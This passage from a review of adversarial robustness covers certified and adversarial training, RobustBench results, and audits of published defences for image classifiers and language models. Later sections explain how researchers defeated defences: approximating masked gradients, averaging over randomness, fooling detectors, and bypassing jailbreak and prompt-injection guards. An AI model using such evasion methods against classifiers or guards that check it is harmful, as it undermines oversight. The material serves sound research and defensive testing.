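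The contrast overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because the certified network has only five layers, while the leader is far larger and trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Melis and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a certified network with the same design as their adversarially trained one. The certified network had lower clean accuracy (53.69% versus 73.55%) and lower accuracy under AutoAttack (36.69% versus 41.99%), but they could prove it robust for 35.84% of the images.

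### Progress since 2020

That 35.84% is hardly better than the 35.28% that plain interval training achieves with careful tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods the same way and concluded that progress at larger budgets has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings by performance on the test images, so the published figures overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

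Certified accuracy has improved more at smaller perturbation budgets. At 2/255, plain interval training certifies 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy.

Faster verifiers would help only at some perturbation budgets. In checks on six networks for that competition, the leading verifier reached its 1,000-second limit in 2,994 of 60,000 cases. One network, trained for 8/255, had a certified accuracy of 35.49%, and the verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of its images, so unlimited computing time could raise its certified accuracy to 36.83% at most. For a wide network trained for 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images, so much of that network's robustness may still be unproven.

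Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report a contrary result in *Veriphi*. On CIFAR-10, they certified 94% at small perturbations with adversarial training and almost nothing with interval training. Bounds widen as the perturbation budget grows, so a network that a verifier cannot certify at 8/255 may be easy to verify at a much smaller budget. The result is a reason to try adversarial training first when the budget is tiny, but not at the usual budget.

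A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition. The winner had one such case, and an early prototype had 955. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that other programs can check.

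SortNet, an older design, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.39%. It limits how fast the network's output can change. If the score that separates two labels is m, and it can change at most K times as fast as the input, then no input change smaller than m/K can reverse the decision. For an ordinary network, the only value of K that is easy to calculate is the product of the limits for each layer, which is usually far too high. For example, if each of ten layers can double a change, the product is 1,024.

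*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 for ℓ2 changes by using layers that rotate their input without stretching it. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, compared with at most 32 million for most earlier networks of this type. On ImageNet, they improve on the certified accuracy of earlier ones by up to eight percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Unlike smoothing, the method needs no random sampling, so its guarantee is deterministic.

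### Changes that a certificate does not cover

Even the largest radius in the ImageNet table is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 lets an attacker change ten pixels by 80 levels each or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values.

The guarantee is even weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the leading ℓ∞ results for smoothing come from converting ℓ2 radii. A change of ε in each of n values has an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√n. The radius of 0.64 from the worked example gives about 3/255 for a 32×32 colour image, but only 0.4/255 for a 224×224 one. A guarantee of 8/255 at the larger size would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

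Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares would give a different answer. Large images partly offset this limit because they remain recognisable under heavier noise, which allows a larger σ.

A certificate also guarantees nothing about changes outside its budget, such as fog or a slight rotation. Researchers can include such changes in the budget, but the ranges they can verify may be tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The budget can also apply to training data, as in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

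### Certificates for text

A certificate for text needs a list of permitted changes instead of a numerical budget. For example, the attacker might be allowed to replace each word with any of its listed synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms per word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Interval bounds can cover all of them at once because language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so a verifier can start from ranges wide enough to include the word and its synonyms. The proof does not cover changes in word order or synonyms missing from the list.

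A method called erase-and-check defends against inserted tokens by running a filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocking the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, the method checks the full text and the 20 versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end. One of these 21 texts is the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the method also blocks the altered prompt. This holds whichever tokens the attacker adds, and for any filter that always gives the same answer for the same text.

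The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that the filter detects, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the prompt. Checking also takes much more computation if the extra tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A 50-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens requires 20,876 checks. More checks cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, 21 checks per prompt could block up to 21% of harmless prompts.

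Randomised preprocessing resembles smoothing but has no comparable guarantee. A typical version randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. A theorem could cover an attacker who changes a few characters, but jailbreaks are not limited to changing a few characters. The defence's success therefore depends on whether the particular attack still works after its characters change. Rando and colleagues count random preprocessing among the defences whose security nobody can formally analyse or quantify.

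Certifying that a language model never produces harmful output is even harder. For an image classifier, the proof only has to show that the label stays the same. A language model's answer should change with the prompt, so the proof would need a precise test for harm. Researchers usually use a second language model to judge harm. Rando and colleagues describe such models as less reliable than human judges and possibly open to attack themselves. A proof that the second model would never flag an answer as harmful would therefore carry over that model's mistakes. People without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. The definition of a successful attack is also unclear, since a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed no meaningful new weakness.

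## Benchmark experiments on adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it as it trains. Most of the top models on RobustBench use this method. They have no proofs of robustness, so progress has depended on better attacks to test them as well as better training.

### Two gradient attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but their attack took too much computation for extensive use. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a much faster one, the fast gradient sign method, from their linear explanation of adversarial examples. It replaces the weights in the formula ε·sign(w) with the gradient of the loss:

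x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)),

where ∇L(x, y) is the gradient, with respect to the image x, of the loss for the correct label y. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a single full-sized step can overshoot the most damaging changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

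x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step size is 2 and a pixel's red value starts at 120. Four upward steps take it to 128, and a fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from many different starting points.

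### The min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by the one-step attack. On handwritten digits, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely produce difficult examples. The test was lenient because it used the same attack as the training.

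Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the goal instead of from a particular attack. They looked for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change within the budget and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: to find parameters that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it.

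PGD only approximates the inner maximum and could stop at a poor solution. To check whether it does, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

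The outer step also needs a justification, because the worst change to an image depends on the parameters, which training keeps updating. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient calculated at the worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in the experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

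Adversarial training can still fail if the attack is too simple or the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network using the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget, it learned to resist only the narrow set of changes that this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. When they trained a small network with PGD, it sometimes gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same network worked well. A robust decision boundary has to keep its distance from every training image, so it is more complicated and requires a larger network to represent it.

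### One training update and its cost

A typical update for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 now runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, often 1,024 or 2,048, with their labels.
2. Add a small random change to each image.
3. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, leaving the parameters alone.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images.
5. Use the gradient of this loss to update the parameters, as in ordinary training.

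The program then has to generate new adversarial examples for the next batch, because the network has changed.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in forward passes, where one pass is the computation needed to classify a batch once. An ordinary update takes about three passes, one to compute the loss and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the parameters. A PGD step takes two, since it needs the gradient only for the image. An adversarial update with ten PGD steps takes 27 passes: 20 for the steps, one for the network's output on the clean images, and six for the final loss and its gradient. This is about nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. By the same count, the seven-step version that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes 17 passes, or nearly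 six times as much as an ordinary update.

### The TRADES loss

Computing the final loss takes six passes rather than three because most recent work compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced this loss, called TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They observed that an attacker can succeed on an image either because the classifier already gets it wrong, or because the classifier gets it right but the decision boundary is less than ε away. The error rate under attack is the sum of the rates of these two cases, and a trainer can weight them separately.

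Zhang and colleagues derived the loss for two classes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version for many classes, which in simplified form is

L(x, y) + β × max over x′ of KL(p(x), p(x′)).

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, x′ is any image within the budget, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack and does not use the label.

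The effect of β can be seen on a line from 0 to 1 divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives every point the same label scores 50% on both. Training with a very small β leads to the first classifier, and a very large β leads to the second.

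On real images, a larger β does not always increase robustness. In the 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with values of β from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% over that range. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% by β = 6.

### How AutoAttack and RobustBench standardise the measurement

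Early robustness figures were hard to compare because each team chose its own attack, and measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network were weaker than any of these, leaving at least 64.2% correctly classified.

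AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, including improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses only the network's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 40-step PGD attack typically gives an accuracy about one percentage point higher and takes much less computation.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, can be larger for new defences. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module that rescales a network's internal values. The module raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, a gain less than a third as large.

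RobustBench publishes AutoAttack results for networks on the same test images, with a separate ranking for each dataset and budget. It also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced, since a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses peculiar to one defence. For example, a 2024 network with a defence called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the defence. RobustBench ranks the network by the lower figure, which puts it second on CIFAR-10. Many other defences have lost far more accuracy when researchers re-tested them with adaptive attacks.

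### Robust overfitting and the need for more images

Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical case on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of parameter updates, at epoch 100, and then dropped with further training.

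One remedy is to stop training early. A team led by Zekai Wang, which held the CIFAR-10 record in 2023, set aside 1,024 training images, tested the network on them after every pass and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy. Another remedy is to soften the labels, so that the network is not trained to assign all probability to one class.

Adding training data is the more effective remedy, as the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. A 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with additional unlabelled photographs, scores 59.53% on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, although the two networks also differ in design. In 2021, a team led by Sven Gowal found that generated images helped about as much as real ones. Their network reached 66.10% with 100 million images from a generative model, compared with 65.87% for a network of the same design trained with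 additional real photographs and 57.14% for an earlier network of that design trained without extra images.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data more cleanly by training one network design several times and changing only the share of generated images. Increasing that share from zero to 90% raised accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40% on clean images and from 56.85% to 73.77% under 40-step PGD. The low clean accuracy of many robust networks is therefore partly due to too little data. The generated images also made early stopping unnecessary, because robust accuracy was still rising when Wu and colleagues tripled the length of training.

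### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows how the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 have risen. Network size also grew over this period, so the gains do not come from the listed changes alone.

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
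| Unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million better generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, still ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026. The test set has 10,000 images, so the network's score has a sampling error of about ±0.9 percentage points, and small differences between the top scores mean little.

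At least one published network that is not on the board does better. The largest network that Wu and colleagues trained reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. It is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas nearly all the networks at the top of the board are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Recent gains from other changes are modest. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used an image generator's internal representations as well as its images, and raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

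*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled towards agreement with its neighbours, and they start from random states. Because the network's answers vary from run to run, Habibi and colleagues tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They warn that the figure is not directly comparable with those on RobustBench. Robustness also dropped sharply when they changed one oscillator setting. If the result held up, it would remove the main drawback of robust training, but it first needs to be tested with independent attacks.

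### Scaling laws and the projected plateau

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen with more data and larger networks, which raises the question of how far scale alone could take it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. In the full formula, B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Better images lower the loss, including E.

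The formula showed that model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at about the same rate, and that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. They then reached 73.71% with more computation.

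Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fitted curve is projected to level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, around a billion times more than the record network, which took a little over 10^21. That computation would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

A forecast across nine orders of magnitude deserves caution. The formula assumes that some loss will always remain, and the data are used only to estimate how much. All the networks shared one basic design and one training recipe, so the curve describes what that combination can achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires better algorithms and designs, and the transformer results fit that view.

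### Attacked images that also fool people

The plateau may partly reflect a fault in the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected limit for networks.

They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

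The study had only three participants, all from the research team. But they were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the same images before the attack, so poor image quality alone cannot explain their errors. The result also weakens the common assumption that changes within the 8/255 budget never alter what an image shows. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are much further apart than 8/255, but an image can come to look like a deer without getting close to any particular photograph of a deer.

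Attacks on robust networks are especially likely to change an input's correct label, because changing the answer of a network that ignores meaningless patterns requires altering features that people use too. As networks improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore come from test labels that no longer fit the altered inputs.

### Training data at a larger scale

Bartoldson and colleagues studied one small dataset. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks did not rely on access to the models, and there was no limit on how much they could change an image. They included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, artistic renderings and some natural corruptions. The researchers measured how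 often an attack made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly.

On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often against models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points less often against models with ten times as many parameters. But larger models usually have larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.5. The most robust model was trained on only 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

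These results are consistent with the large gains from generated images on CIFAR-10, where the additional images were used in adversarial training, so the network also learned from attacks on each one. Zimmerli and colleagues looked mainly at models without such training, and for these, additional ordinary data improved robustness little. Their comparison is also observational, since the models differ in design and training method as well as in scale. None of the attacks searched for a particular model's weaknesses.

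### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

RobustBench reports the clean accuracy of robust networks but not that of ordinary networks on the same images. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 robust networks. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust networks lose on average, compared first with the best ordinary network on each dataset and then with ordinary networks of similar design.

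| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Loss against the best | Loss against similar designs | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first comparison overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs or much more training data. It does show how much accuracy someone who needs a robust network has to give up. The second comparison comes closer to the effect of the training itself. However, for 94 of its 184 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same design and used the figure for a related design. The last column excludes these 94 networks.

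The averages also include many old networks. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are only 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, but the gap is 21.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. Even a small gap can mean many more mistakes. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 50 of 10,000 clean images, while the RobustBench leader misclassifies 632.

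### Attacks outside the benchmark

A robustness score at 8/255 may not hold for a slightly larger budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks exceeded that limit. A score in one norm also does not establish robustness in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) used attacks in three norms to test ten RobustBench networks ranked by their ℓ∞ results, and found severe failures that the usual test does not reveal.

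Training on one type of attack may also give little protection against a new type. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The networks were robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to colours absent from training. A defender who trains on known attacks therefore has to guess which of their features a new attack will share. The same problem arises in the adversarial training of language models.

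The benchmark also averages over images that the attacker did not choose. A robust accuracy of 73.71% means the attack fails on about three images in four. If an attacker can try ten different images and needs only one to succeed, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7371^10, or about 95%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The 95% figure is more relevant to a spammer or malware author, who can discard failed attempts and try again with other material.

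## Independent re-tests of published defences

Without a certificate, the evidence that a defence works is that attacks on it have failed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search missed existing ones. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, which a critic can refute with a single successful attack. They add that attacks very often fail because the researcher made a correctable mistake in applying them. The designers of a defence have little incentive to look for such a mistake, since they hope the attack fails. From 2016, other researchers therefore re-tested published defences with their own attacks.

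### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but they are harder to find.

In the linear classifier described earlier, a budget of 8/255 is enough to lower an image's score from 0.48 to −0.48 and so change its label. If the developer rounds every score to six decimal places, the loss changes in tiny steps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the classifier appears robust in the test. But the image that scores −0.48 is still within the budget, and the classifier still mislabels it.

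Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use finely rounded scores to show that gradient-free attacks can outperform gradient-based ones. An attacker can change one input value at a time and measure how the score changes. Raising a value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003, which is more than 300 rounding steps. An even easier method is to leave out the rounding while searching for an adversarial input, then restore it for the final test.

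In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed general methods for attacking defences that mask gradients by design. If a defence contains a step such as rounding, the attacker runs that step normally but calculates the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function. If the defence changes each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it processes the image in a long loop, which can make the gradient extremely small or large, the attacker reformulates the search to bypass the loop.

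### Audits of image defences

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Its designers presented it at a leading security conference in 2016. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a rebuttal the same year, and in 2017 they introduced stronger attacks that later audits started from.

Other researchers had meanwhile tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. One was a network with an extra output class for adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool the detector as well, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed for an unprotected network.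 They evaded the other nine detectors too. Five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors recognised side effects of particular attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detectors could avoid those side effects.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

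One of the defeated defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had tested it against attacks on a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged the gradient over random patterns reduced accuracy to zero.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Many of the teams had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack.

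Some of the mistakes were subtle. A method called asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack. But the designers' attack used its limited changes to the image to raise the scores of several detectors, when it only had to fool the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. An attack that targeted one label at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Another defence was so erratic that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

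The table shows CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues, and the others come from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend: cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros; with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
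| k-Winners-Take-All: keeps only the largest values in each layer; with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net: deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image; with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version that classifies with the detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

All five defences were less robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training, even though four of them used adversarial training. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples. If an added defence stops that attack from finding them, the network never learns to resist them.

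These counts do not give a failure rate for all defences, since Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences they tested for variety. The ICLR audit is better evidence of how common the problem was, because it covered every accepted paper of the kind it examined. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the cycle of new defences and successful attacks continues. It says adversarial training has survived adaptive tests, but concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and robustness to the full range of relevant attacks.

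### Leaderboard scores under standard and tailored attacks

Standard attacks are enough to defeat the weakest defences. Four networks on RobustBench, from 2019 and 2020 defence papers, classify 89% to 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack, their accuracy falls to 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, close to the 0% that an ordinary network scores. Two of the four papers appeared at leading conferences.

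Other defences score well until someone designs an attack for them. MeanSparse is an addition to the network that tops the leaderboard. It appeared to raise that network's score from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly lower than without MeanSparse. When its designers added MeanSparse to another network, the score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the tailored attack.

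Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace a tailored attack. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same thirteen defences, and their tool only partly defeated two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises, but no agent broke more than 21% of those taken from real research code. Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since.

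### A one-character change to a test

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented a re-test of a defence published at a leading security conference. The defence classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 100% of a sample of images under its designers' own attack. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the test to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

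*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives a longer history of what appears to be the same defence, Sabre, which processes each image before classifying it. The original paper already contained warning signs. On a speech dataset, Sabre's reported accuracy was higher with an attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%). Its reported accuracy was also about 93% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn any image uniform grey.

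The cause was an error in the test code, which replaced Sabre's usable gradient with a poor approximation. Changing one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them:

- One version rounded the inputs with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. With a better gradient, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although Carlini had to train the network because the designers had not supplied one.
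- The next version rounded the inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and produced an apparent robust accuracy of 90%. Leaving out the rounding during the search reduced it to 0%.
- The final version had no rounding. Adding a minus sign to the attack's step size cut its accuracy to 4%.

Although Sabre is only one case, and a bad one, its reviewers accepted results that no correct test could have produced, on what Carlini considers the best-understood problem in adversarial machine learning.

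### Rules for testing a defence

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons of the early audits into a checklist. Designers should state a threat model precise enough for others to test, and critics should keep to it. Designers may keep some information secret, but only if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For example, they may keep secret the random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random number added to every output, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it.

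The designers should then attack the complete defence themselves, using everything they know about it. Success against older attacks means little, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Several checks show whether the attack itself is working:

- With an unlimited budget, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a different one.
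- A larger budget should produce more successes.
- An attack with many steps should do better than an attack with one.
- An attack with white-box access should do better than random search or an attack without gradients.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference, otherwise the search stopped too early.

Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its designers' own results. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network, so the white-box attack failed to find some adversarial examples that existed.

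Finally, designers should release their code and the exact model they tested. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as proof, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

### The same pattern in language models

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that, by early 2025, adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. They warned that research on language models could repeat this history, and that errors would be harder to catch.

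Defences for language models are harder to re-test than defences for image classifiers, partly because a useful check on the test itself no longer works. If an attack can change an image without limit and still cannot fool the classifier, the test must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, while people still found attacks that worked, so researchers could learn little about either the model or the test from a failed automated attack. Harm is also harder to define than a wrong label. Re-tests need more computing power, since even the smallest models commonly used in this research had about seven billion parameters. The provider of a proprietary model can also change it at any time. If a known attack stops working, outsiders cannot tell whether the provider has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that attack.

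Schwinn and colleagues propose testing attacks on simpler tasks with a known solution. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a certain hidden phrase. The developer then knows that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that misses it is too weak, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. They concede that such tasks could draw attention away from real threats. Image defences that resisted small pixel changes failed against simple colour changes, and people have found rewordings that automated attacks on language models missed.

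Language models may be easier to defend in one way, because a guard classifier can check their answers for harm, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives no sign that someone altered the image. Early results with guard classifiers were strong. The failure of the ten image detectors therefore does not mean that guard classifiers will fail too.

Schwinn and colleagues expected the cost of independent re-tests to discourage them. But in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced most of the twelve had reported almost no successful attacks.

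### Whether unlimited attackers overstate the risk

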